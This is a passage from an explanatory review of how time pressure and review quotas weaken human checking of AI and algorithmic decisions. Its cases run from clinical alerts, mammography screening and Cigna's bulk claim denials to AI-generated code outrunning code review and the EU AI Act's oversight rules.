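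*Effect of a clinical decision support system on stroke care quality* (Zhang, Ding and Jing, 2026) describes a far larger stroke trial, which randomised 77 Chinese hospitals and enrolled 21,603 patients up to seven days after their symptoms began. According to BMJ Group, the researchers see the system as a promising way to manage hospital care and prevent further strokes. Any such benefit depends mainly on giving the right care over several days rather than on saving minutes.

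### Sepsis alerts

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection. Delays in recognising and treating it are associated with worse outcomes, but the early signs on a hospital ward can be subtle, according to Critical Care Reviews. An alert can therefore help by revealing a case that staff had missed or by speeding up treatment of one they already suspected.

*Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a 2026 review, describes two randomised trials in which alerts sped up treatment. One included 598 emergency patients with sepsis at a single hospital. An alert in the patient's electronic record, together with an automatic message to a pharmacist, cut the median time to antibiotics from 3.0 hours to 2.3. Patients in the alert group also spent a median of 24.1 of the following 28 days alive and out of hospital, compared with 22.5 in the other group. Notifying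 a pharmacist who could act on the alert may have mattered as much as detecting the sepsis.

The other trial used a machine-learning alert in a Thai hospital. The share of patients who received antibiotics within an hour rose from 60.1% to 68.4%, but the median time fell only from 50 minutes to 46. Both results can be true because many patients were close to the one-hour mark, so treating them a few minutes sooner could bring them under it. The 8-point gain makes the change look larger than it was for a typical patient.

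Alerts don't always speed up treatment. *Do Customized Electronic Health Records-Based Sepsis Alerts Help Clinicians Treat Suspected Sepsis* reports that an alert did not shorten the time to an antibiotic order among 7,084 emergency patients with suspected sepsis. In 22% of cases, the alert went off after the doctor had ordered antibiotics, much as the recommendations in the trauma experiment often arrived after clinicians had answered. The other 78% of alerts came before the order, so late alerts don't fully explain the result. Doctors may already have suspected sepsis in many of those patients, or had other reasons to wait.

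The largest sepsis trial, SCREEN, was a stepped-wedge trial led from Riyadh that covered 60,055 patients on hospital wards. HealthDay's *Electronic Sepsis Screening Reduces 90-Day In-Hospital Mortality* (2024) reports that fewer patients died in hospital within 90 days with electronic screening than without it. Staff did respond to the alerts, since patients with an alert were more likely to get a blood lactate test and intravenous fluids.

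SCREEN's alert applied a simple rule based on breathing rate, blood pressure and mental state, with no machine learning. The Thai trial's model was significantly better than that rule at identifying sepsis, but the evidence that alerts save lives is stronger for the rule because its trial was about 100 times larger. If 14% of patients die without an alert and an alert reduces deaths by 19%, a trial that randomises individual patients needs about 2,450 in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The Thai trial had groups of 256 and 318.

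*Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments*, a meta-analysis, found that 14% of patients died across 18 studies and that alerts were associated with a 19% lower risk of death (95% confidence interval 9% to 29%). Alerts were not associated with admission to intensive care. Hospitals that introduce alerts often train their staff at the same time, so the lower risk of death may overstate the effect of the alerts themselves. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*, a 2025 review of machine-learning alerts, found that only 3 of its 11 studies measured what happened in real care, while the others built or tested models.

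An alert's effect may also depend on who receives it. A New York trial listed by PlainTrial began in November 2023 and aims to enrol 25,668 emergency patients. It compares sending alerts to nurses, to prescribing clinicians, to both and to neither. The results could show whether alerts work better when they go to the person who sees the patient first or the person who can order treatment.

### Advice on the diagnosis itself

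Even accurate advice may not change a patient's care plan. MARS-ED, a randomised trial in one Dutch emergency department, tested a machine-learning score that predicts a patient's risk of dying within 31 days from age, sex and routine blood tests. According to ReachMD, the score predicted deaths better than physicians did and differed from what they expected in about half of cases. It changed the plan for only 1 of 644 patients. Admissions and length of stay were similar with and without it.

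This isn't necessarily underreliance, because a physician can believe that a patient's risk of death is higher than it looked and still have no better treatment to offer. Unlike an alert for a blocked artery, a risk score doesn't point to a specific procedure. The trial was also too small to settle most questions about patients' health.

Much of the medical research on large language models compares answers instead of testing patient care. *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* describes a randomised trial in which 92 practising physicians answered five cases with or without GPT-4, a much older model than those available in 2026. Ahn's *Impact of an Evidence-Based Large Language Model (LLM) Diagnostic Decision Support System* describes a South Korean trial that recruited doctors with recent emergency experience. Trials like these can show whether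 a model improves a doctor's answers, but not whether patients get treatment sooner or recover better.

In a paper in *Science* in April 2026, Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues compared second opinions from a language model with those from human experts on randomly selected patients in a real emergency room. The study tested the model on the incomplete records that doctors work with, but it didn't test what doctors would do with the model's opinion during a shift. A commentator quoted by Medical Brief said that the work "does not demonstrate that AI is safe for routine clinical use".

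Advice can also create work. In 21.2% of cases in *ChatGPT-4 Versus Emergency Physicians for Walk-In ED Patients*, a small feasibility study, the model picked up details of the medical history that the physician hadn't recorded. It also tended to recommend more tests and admissions than the physicians did. Extra tests may be right for the patient, but in a crowded department they make everyone else wait longer. A study that judges each recommendation separately can't measure that delay.

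*Prospective evaluation of a large language model clinical decision support system* (2026) reports an early-stage evaluation of SHAKED, a system built on several language models, with patients in an emergency department. It describes the prospective evidence for AI decision support in emergency departments as limited.

### Fewer readings in breast screening

AI can also relieve time pressure by reducing the number of decisions people have to make. MASAI, a Swedish trial, randomly assigned 105,915 women to ordinary breast screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram, or to screening with AI. The AI determined whether one or two radiologists would read each mammogram and helped them find suspicious areas. Radiologists had no special deadline, so the trial doesn't show how AI affects hurried reading.

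In an interim analysis of AI-supported mammography screening, the AI reduced readings by 44.3%, from two per examination to about 1.1. A single reader, reassured by the AI, might miss a cancer that a second reader would have caught. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (2026) tested this by counting interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not detect and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years.

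The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* reports an interval cancer rate of 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* reports that this is 12% lower than with ordinary screening, which implies a rate of about 1.76 per 1,000 for ordinary screening. The difference is roughly 11 women between groups of 53,000 each. A rough calculation gives a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 19% higher with AI, so the apparent reduction could be chance. The researchers aimed to show that AI screening was no more than 20% worse, and the result just meets that standard.

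The saved time would leave radiologists less hurried if a hospital let them spend longer on each remaining mammogram, but not if it employed fewer of them.

### Which trials could detect harm from wrong advice

A trial can detect harm only in the patients it counts. A study of how quickly sepsis patients get antibiotics leaves out people without sepsis who get unnecessary antibiotics after a false alarm, and anyone whose nurse was busy responding to that alarm.

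| Trial | Patients counted | Harm from missed cases | Harm from false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Houston stroke alerts | People who had a thrombectomy | Only if they still had the procedure | Not counted |
| Two randomised trials of faster antibiotics | People with sepsis | Would appear as slower treatment | Not counted |
| SCREEN | Patients on hospital wards | Would appear as deaths | Only if it led to deaths |
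| LungIMPACT | People who had an X-ray | Experts reviewed AI errors | Experts reviewed AI errors |
| MASAI | Women invited to screening | Interval cancers | Unnecessary recalls |

In *Automated detection of intracranial large vessel occlusions using Viz.ai software*, Karamchandani, Helms and colleagues (2022) compared the stroke software's results with neuroradiologists' readings across a hospital network. This kind of study can count missed blockages and false alerts, but it cannot show how these errors affected patients.

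Rates of death and interval cancer reflect both the harm from wrong advice and the benefits of right advice. In SCREEN, the death rate would still have fallen if wrong advice had harmed a few patients while right advice saved many. To measure the harm separately, researchers have to identify the cases the AI got wrong and follow what happened to those patients.

In a study by Woznitza and colleagues, the AI and the radiology report disagreed about at least one finding on 28,261 X-rays, and experts reviewed 26,505 of them. Only 18% of the AI's nodule findings on the reviewed X-rays were right. The figure for all X-rays may be higher, because the experts reviewed only disagreements. The paper reports that 6,750 disagreements had findings that needed action, but this number seems to include the 1,756 X-rays that nobody reviewed. The recommendations it lists add up to 4,994, or 19% of the X-rays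 reviewed.

The AI marked 503 of the 558 X-rays from people with lung cancer as abnormal. In 53 of these cases, the radiology report was normal, and the median time to diagnosis was 106 days, compared with 38 days when both were abnormal. The people writing those 53 reports seem to have rejected correct advice, but the AI may have marked something other than the cancer, and the researchers knew of only a few definite reporting mistakes. In another 33 cases, both the AI result and the report were normal, and the median time to diagnosis was 177 days. The people writing the reports could see the AI's findings from the start, so it's impossible to tell how many of those 33 cancers they would have found if they hadn't seen its normal result.

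## Deadlines and review quotas at work

AI reduced the number of readings that radiologists had to do in breast screening, but in many other jobs it increases the number of decisions people have to make. A company that uses AI to write code, draft letters or flag suspicious payments can soon have more code, letters and alerts than its staff can examine. If managers then raise targets to match the AI's output, reviewers have less time to check each piece of the AI's work.

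This pressure usually comes from a quota, as at border control, and not from a countdown on each case.

### The arithmetic of a review quota

Suppose a reviewer has to approve or reject 400 AI-generated decisions in an eight-hour day. That leaves 72 seconds for each. If a real check takes four minutes, the reviewer can check only 120 of them, or 30%. In general,

share of cases checked = working time / (number of cases × time for a real check)

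If the AI's output doubles to 800 cases a day, the reviewer has 36 seconds for each and can check only 15%.

The company can leave the other 280 cases in a queue that grows by 280 a day, hire more reviewers (it would need three and a third in total), or have the cases approved unchecked. Unchecked approval makes the AI's answer the organisation's decision and puts a person's name on it, but it provides no evidence that the answer is right.

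Suppose the AI is wrong in 5% of cases, its errors are spread evenly, and a real check finds 80% of them.

| | Checked | Approved unchecked |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 120 | 280 |
| AI errors | 6 | 14 |
| Errors the reviewer finds | 4.8 | 0 |
| Share of approved cases that are wrong | 1.0% | 5.0% |

Once approved, all of these cases look the same. Someone who assumes that each one passed a real check will expect about 1% to be wrong, but 3.8% are. A manager who sees from the same records that someone clears 400 cases a day may conclude that 400 is a reasonable target.

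Checking 120 cases thoroughly isn't always the best use of the day. If a 72-second look finds a quarter of all errors, looking briefly at every case catches 5 of the 20 errors, about as many as the thorough checks. And when the AI is rarely wrong on a certain kind of case, a check may not be worth the time. Since approving those cases unread hides the fact that nobody has looked at them, the organisation could openly let the AI decide them and examine a random sample to see how often it is wrong.

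### Bulk denials at Cigna

In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that doctors at Cigna, one of the largest American health insurers, were rejecting claims in batches without opening the patients' files. The company's system, PxDx ("procedure to diagnosis"), compares each claim with a list of tests and treatments that Cigna accepts for each diagnosis. It is more than a decade old and applies fixed rules, so it is not AI in the modern sense. Many states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds.

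Internal documents showed that Cigna's doctors denied over 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One former Cigna doctor said it took 10 seconds to do 50 at a time. The company also sent its doctors a monthly scorecard showing how many of these cases they had cleared.

One doctor denied 121,000 claims in those two months, which is about 40 hours of work at 1.2 seconds each. At four minutes each, the claims would have taken over 8,000 hours, or about 25 doctors working full-time for the same period. Alan Muney, the former executive whose team built the system, told ProPublica that manual review would mean hiring many more doctors.

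Those 40 hours also suggest that the lack of patient files was a bigger problem than hurry. The doctor could have spent several times as long on each claim, but would still have had almost nothing to check. Extra time helps reviewers find errors only if they have the evidence.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it had created the system to speed up payment for certain routine screenings, and disputed that its doctors could reject claims without examining them. It added that the reviews take place after treatment, so they affect who pays but don't deny anyone care. Muney said the system identified claims Cigna had a right to deny.

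Neither the speed of the reviews nor the number of appeals shows how many denials were wrong. Cigna estimated that only 5% of people would appeal. If one in ten of 300,000 denials were wrong, and people appealed wrong denials at that rate, appeals would reveal at most 1,500 of the 30,000 wrong denials. One patient, himself a doctor, persisted after Cigna called his $350 vitamin D test medically unnecessary. An independent reviewer overruled the company seven months after the test.

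Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. Cigna called the suit baseless and said that only a small subset of services goes through PxDx (Hilton, *Plaintiff drops out of lawsuit accusing Cigna of improperly rejecting claims*). In March 2025 the judge allowed part of the case to continue but dismissed the claims that Cigna had wrongly denied benefits, which the plaintiffs may amend (Bloomberg Government, *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court's Go-Ahead*, 2025). He also agreed that three plaintiffs lacked standing to claim that PxDx had denied their treatment (InsuranceNewsNet, *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*).

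The two sides in the case were still gathering evidence in August 2026. In their *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), they said Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, and they proposed that the plaintiffs apply on 29 October 2026 to represent a wider class of patients. The court's existing schedule set the trial for November 2027. A second class action over PxDx is under way in Connecticut.

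### Reported 20-second checks in Gaza

The most serious allegation of hurried review concerns Israel's choice of bombing targets in Gaza. In April 2024, +972 Magazine published an investigation based on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, who described an AI system called Lavender that marked people as suspected members of armed groups. The officers said staff often spent about 20 seconds on a target before authorising a strike, mainly to confirm that the target was a man, even though they knew the system was wrong in about 10% of cases.

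The Israeli military disputed this account. It said it does not use an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone is one, and that its information systems are only tools for analysts. It also said that analysts must independently verify that each target meets the definitions in international law and in the military's directives.

The 20-second figure comes from what officers told a journalist, whereas Cigna's 1.2 seconds comes from company records. If the officers' account is accurate, what they checked matters as much as how long they took. Confirming that the target is a man can reveal an error only when the system has marked a woman. If the system has marked the wrong man, this check will miss the error no matter how long the officer takes.

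### Four seconds to launch an attack

In *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction*, Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2025) report an experiment in which 36 cadets and officers at the Royal Military Academy in Brussels played drone operators. In each scenario, the participants decided whether to attack a group of enemies, sometimes with an AI recommendation and sometimes without one. They had 15 seconds to decide in half of the blocks and 4 seconds in the other half.

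An attack was clearly justified in some scenarios and clearly wrong in others. A third set posed a moral dilemma in which attacking could harm civilians or infrastructure, but holding back could endanger allied troops. The researchers expected people to rely more on the AI under time pressure and to decide differently as a result.

Participants attacked in 96% of the clearly justified scenarios, 2% of the clearly wrong ones and 60% of the dilemmas. The researchers reported an effect on attacks only for the type of scenario, and none for the time limit or the AI.

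This is only weak evidence that neither mattered, because the researchers compared how often people attacked, not how often they followed the AI. If the AI recommended attacking in some dilemmas and holding back in others, people could have followed it closely without attacking more or less often overall. The published statistics also imply that this analysis included only about 28 of the 36 participants.

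Both the AI and the shorter time limit reduced how responsible people felt for their decisions, on a scale from −100 to 100. The average rating was 69 with the AI and 75 without it, and 71 with a 4-second limit and 73 with a 15-second limit. The effect of the time limit was clearest in the dilemmas, where ratings fell from 74 to 70. These differences are small, and people still felt largely responsible on average. Salatino and colleagues suggest that the lower ratings under time pressure fit the idea that hurry leads to overreliance, but people can also feel less responsible because they had no time to think, whether or not they followed the advice.

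### Twice as much code to review

The best evidence that AI can overload the people who review its work comes from software. Programmers usually submit a change as a pull request, which colleagues can review before anyone merges it into the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told staff to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within twelve months.

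They passed that target in April 2026, the tenth month. Pull requests per active developer had risen from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3, and the company's own measure had risen 2.3-fold. Some of that growth might have happened anyway. To estimate how much was due to AI, the researchers compared each developer's output before and after they began using it, relative to colleagues in the same months. Their main estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46. The size of the effect is uncertain because developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it.

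Human review did not keep up with the number of pull requests. Pull requests grew 3.1 times but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many. The share that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. The share that a human approved without comment stayed at about half. Automated AI review grew from about 19% of pull requests to 84%.

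Together, these shares and the growth in volume show roughly what happened to every 100 pull requests the company used to handle.

| | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| Reviewed with a human comment | 39 | 65 |
| Approved by a human without comment | 50 | 146 |
| Not reviewed by any human | 11 | 99 |

The amount of commented review rose by about two-thirds, only slightly more than the number of reviewers did. Each reviewer therefore did about as much of it as before, and nearly all the extra work received approval without comment, automated review or no human review at all. This resembles the capacity example, in which the number of real checks stays fixed while approvals grow.

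An approval without comment doesn't prove that the reviewer hurried. A careful reviewer may find nothing to say, and reviewers may have felt that the automated review had covered the basics. The study also didn't measure how long people spent reading the code.

The waiting times suggest that reviewers were overloaded. Before the surge, the slowest tenth of pull requests that received a human comment took at least 63 hours from first commit to completion. This figure peaked at about 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026. For all merged pull requests, the figure peaked at 66 hours and then fell, because fewer of them received human comments. The company kept up by letting more work bypass its reviewers, a change its official target didn't measure because it counted only merged pull requests.

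### What a flat revert rate can show

He and colleagues found no sign that the code suddenly got worse. Reverts, which are pull requests that undo an earlier change, made up a slightly smaller share of the total than before. The researchers describe the share of pull requests that were merged as essentially flat, although it drifted down from 91% to 85%.

The merge rate is a weak measure of quality when the people who decide what to merge are checking less. The revert rate is better evidence because reverts happen after the code is in use. If the extra code had often broken the product in obvious ways, developers would have had to revert much more of it, so the flat revert rate is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality.

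A steady revert rate doesn't rule out a slow decline in code quality, because developers have to notice a fault before they can revert it. Suppose 20 of 1,000 changes are faulty, and developers notice and revert half of them. Later, 120 of 3,000 changes are faulty, but with fewer people reading the code, developers notice and revert only a quarter. The revert rate is 1% in both periods, although the proportion of faulty changes has doubled and the number of unnoticed faults has risen from 10 to 90.

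Developers can also repair a fault with a new change instead of undoing the old one. Bug fixes per developer grew by an estimated 2.6 times, compared with 1.8 times for pull requests in general. The researchers couldn't tell whether these fixes repaired old faults or new ones made by AI. They found that after merging an AI-written change, its author was no more likely to open a bug fix in the same part of the codebase within two weeks than to open a new feature. That test misses repairs by other people and faults that take longer to appear, such as security holes or code that is hard to maintain.

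Another problem is that the study counted how many pull requests were reverts without linking each one to the change it undid. AI-written pull requests were less likely to be reverts, but this doesn't show that developers were less likely to revert AI-written code. A more direct test would compare the faults later found in changes that humans had reviewed with those found in similar changes that no human had reviewed.

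The results come from one company that was unusually keen on AI and did not limit spending on it. He and colleagues think the gains in output are closer to an upper bound than an average. Companies with older code or smaller gains may put less strain on their reviewers.

### Which changes reviewers skip

Projects that can't review everything could still focus on the riskiest changes, and evidence from open-source software suggests that some do. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that projects reviewed a smaller share of pull requests written by AI agents than of human ones, but that the gap was narrowing. Among projects that merged some changes without review, the unreviewed share of agents' changes was 69% for tests, 41% for reorganised code and 25% for bug fixes. For human authors, it ranged only from 8% to 14%. This looks like a deliberate choice to skip reviewing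 the changes that seem least risky.

*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests people wrote with AI were closed without explicit review. Contributors with little ownership of the code had their AI-assisted changes approved faster and with less scrutiny than core members did. The pattern was reversed for changes written without AI. People who know a codebase less well are probably less able to spot an AI's mistakes in it, so a careful allocation of review would be close to the opposite of what happened with AI-assisted changes.

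In comparisons like these, differences between people can also look like effects of AI. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined open-source code for AI research and found that humans reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no trace of AI. The rate for AI-written ones was typically about 8 points lower, but this gap disappeared after weighting by contributor. People running many AI agents at once had the lowest rates, with fewer than 30% of their pull requests reviewed. In the same active projects followed over time, however, their rate was 40%. Much of the gap existed before such agents were in use, since these people's rate was only about 50% in early 2024.

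### One hour or four

Time pressure can also affect how people use AI to produce work. In *Offloading Score*, Padmakumar, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) asked 40 freelance developers to build small web applications with any AI tools they liked. They gave half the developers one hour and the other half four hours. Software recorded the developers' screens, clicks and keystrokes, and a language model turned each recording into a list of steps.

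The usual measures of reliance don't suit this kind of work, because there is no single piece of advice to accept or reject. The researchers instead estimated how much work the AI had saved. For every step done with AI, a language model wrote out the steps that an average person would have needed without it. If n is the number of steps the developer took and m is the number they would have needed without AI, then

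offloading score = (m − n) / m

In an invented example, a developer takes 10 steps, 3 of them with AI. Without AI, the developer would have needed 11 steps in place of those 3, for a total of 18. The score is (18 − 10) / 18, or 0.44, meaning the AI saved 44% of the steps.

| | One hour | Four hours |
|---|---|---|
| Offloading score | 0.45 | 0.31 |
| Share of final code attributed to AI | 15% | 5% |
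| AI interactions where the developer used the output directly | 26% | 12% |
| AI interactions where the developer rejected the output | 16% | 23% |

The difference in offloading score was statistically significant (p = 0.018), but the difference in the share of AI code was not (p = 0.07). Hurried developers also used the AI more to carry out tasks and less to plan them.

This is weaker evidence about time pressure than it appears. The researchers assumed that time pressure increases reliance and used that assumption to test their score. If the score hadn't differed between the groups, they would have had reason to doubt the score, not the assumption. Several of the studies they cite for the assumption, including those on face matching and tumour cells, found effects that were small or had other possible explanations. A higher score also means only that the AI did more of the work, which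 may be the right choice when someone has only an hour to build an application.

A reviewer might also want to know whether the author understands the code. Afterwards, the developers answered ten questions about how their application worked. Those who had offloaded more tended to do slightly worse, but the correlation was only −0.145. With 40 people, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.44 to 0.17, so there may be no relationship. The researchers found a much stronger correlation of −0.44 after leaving out a group who had offloaded a lot and still understood their code well, but removing people who don't fit a pattern always makes it look stronger. The group may be real, though, since 5 of its 11 members reported using AI for features they didn't know how to build themselves.

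### A theory of managers' judgment

None of these studies shows how years of hurried work with AI affect people's judgment. A paper published online in the *Academy of Management Review* in August 2026 offers a theory. As the University of Bath describes it, managers develop practical wisdom through experience, reflection and dealing with people. Under intense time pressure, they may use AI as a shortcut, stop asking questions and seeking other views, and gradually lose the ability to form their own judgments. The researchers, led by Dirk Lindebaum, call this "epistemic de-skilling".

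They also describe the opposite, "epistemic up-skilling", in which managers use AI to challenge their assumptions and have to fill the gaps in its explanations themselves. They expect this mostly when managers know they will have to justify their decisions.

Nordqvist (2026), in *AI shortcuts may weaken managers' judgment, researchers warn*, stresses that the model is theoretical and that nobody has yet tested it on managers. A test would have to follow people long enough to detect changes in their unaided judgment, and separate the effects of time pressure from those of accountability. Many managers face both, and the theory would be more useful if it predicted which has the stronger effect.

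If de-skilling does happen, an organisation could easily misread it as success. In the switching model from earlier, suppose the AI is right 90% of the time and a manager adopts its answer in half of their disagreements. A manager who is right 80% of the time alone reaches 85% with the AI. If years of shortcuts lower the manager's own accuracy to 70%, their accuracy with the AI falls to 80%. The AI then appears to add 10 points instead of 5, even though the decisions have become worse.

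The form of accountability probably matters too. Cigna's doctors signed every denial, but the scorecards counted how many cases they had cleared. Unlike a signature alone, having to explain a sample of decisions to someone else would give a reviewer a reason to look at the evidence.

### Human oversight in the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people responsible must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the system's output correctly, override or ignore that output, and stop the system.

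Article 14 doesn't set a minimum time for each review or a maximum number of cases per reviewer. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A regulator could argue that a reviewer with 72 seconds for a four-minute check lacks the necessary support, or that such oversight isn't effective. But neither point is explicit in the Act, and a company could provide the training, warnings and stop button without changing the quota.

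The EU AI Act comes closest to regulating the amount of review in its rule for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features. At least two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. This doubles the human review, though each person could still do it in seconds. The rule doesn't cover checking a traveller's face against a passport, and EU or national law can waive it for border control where two checks would be disproportionate.

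These duties do not apply yet. They were due to take effect in August 2026, but an amending law has postponed them to December 2027 for most of the high-risk uses the Act lists, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Even then, Article 14 would not cover most of the cases described here, because the Act exempts systems used only for military purposes and does not list ordinary code review as a high-risk use.
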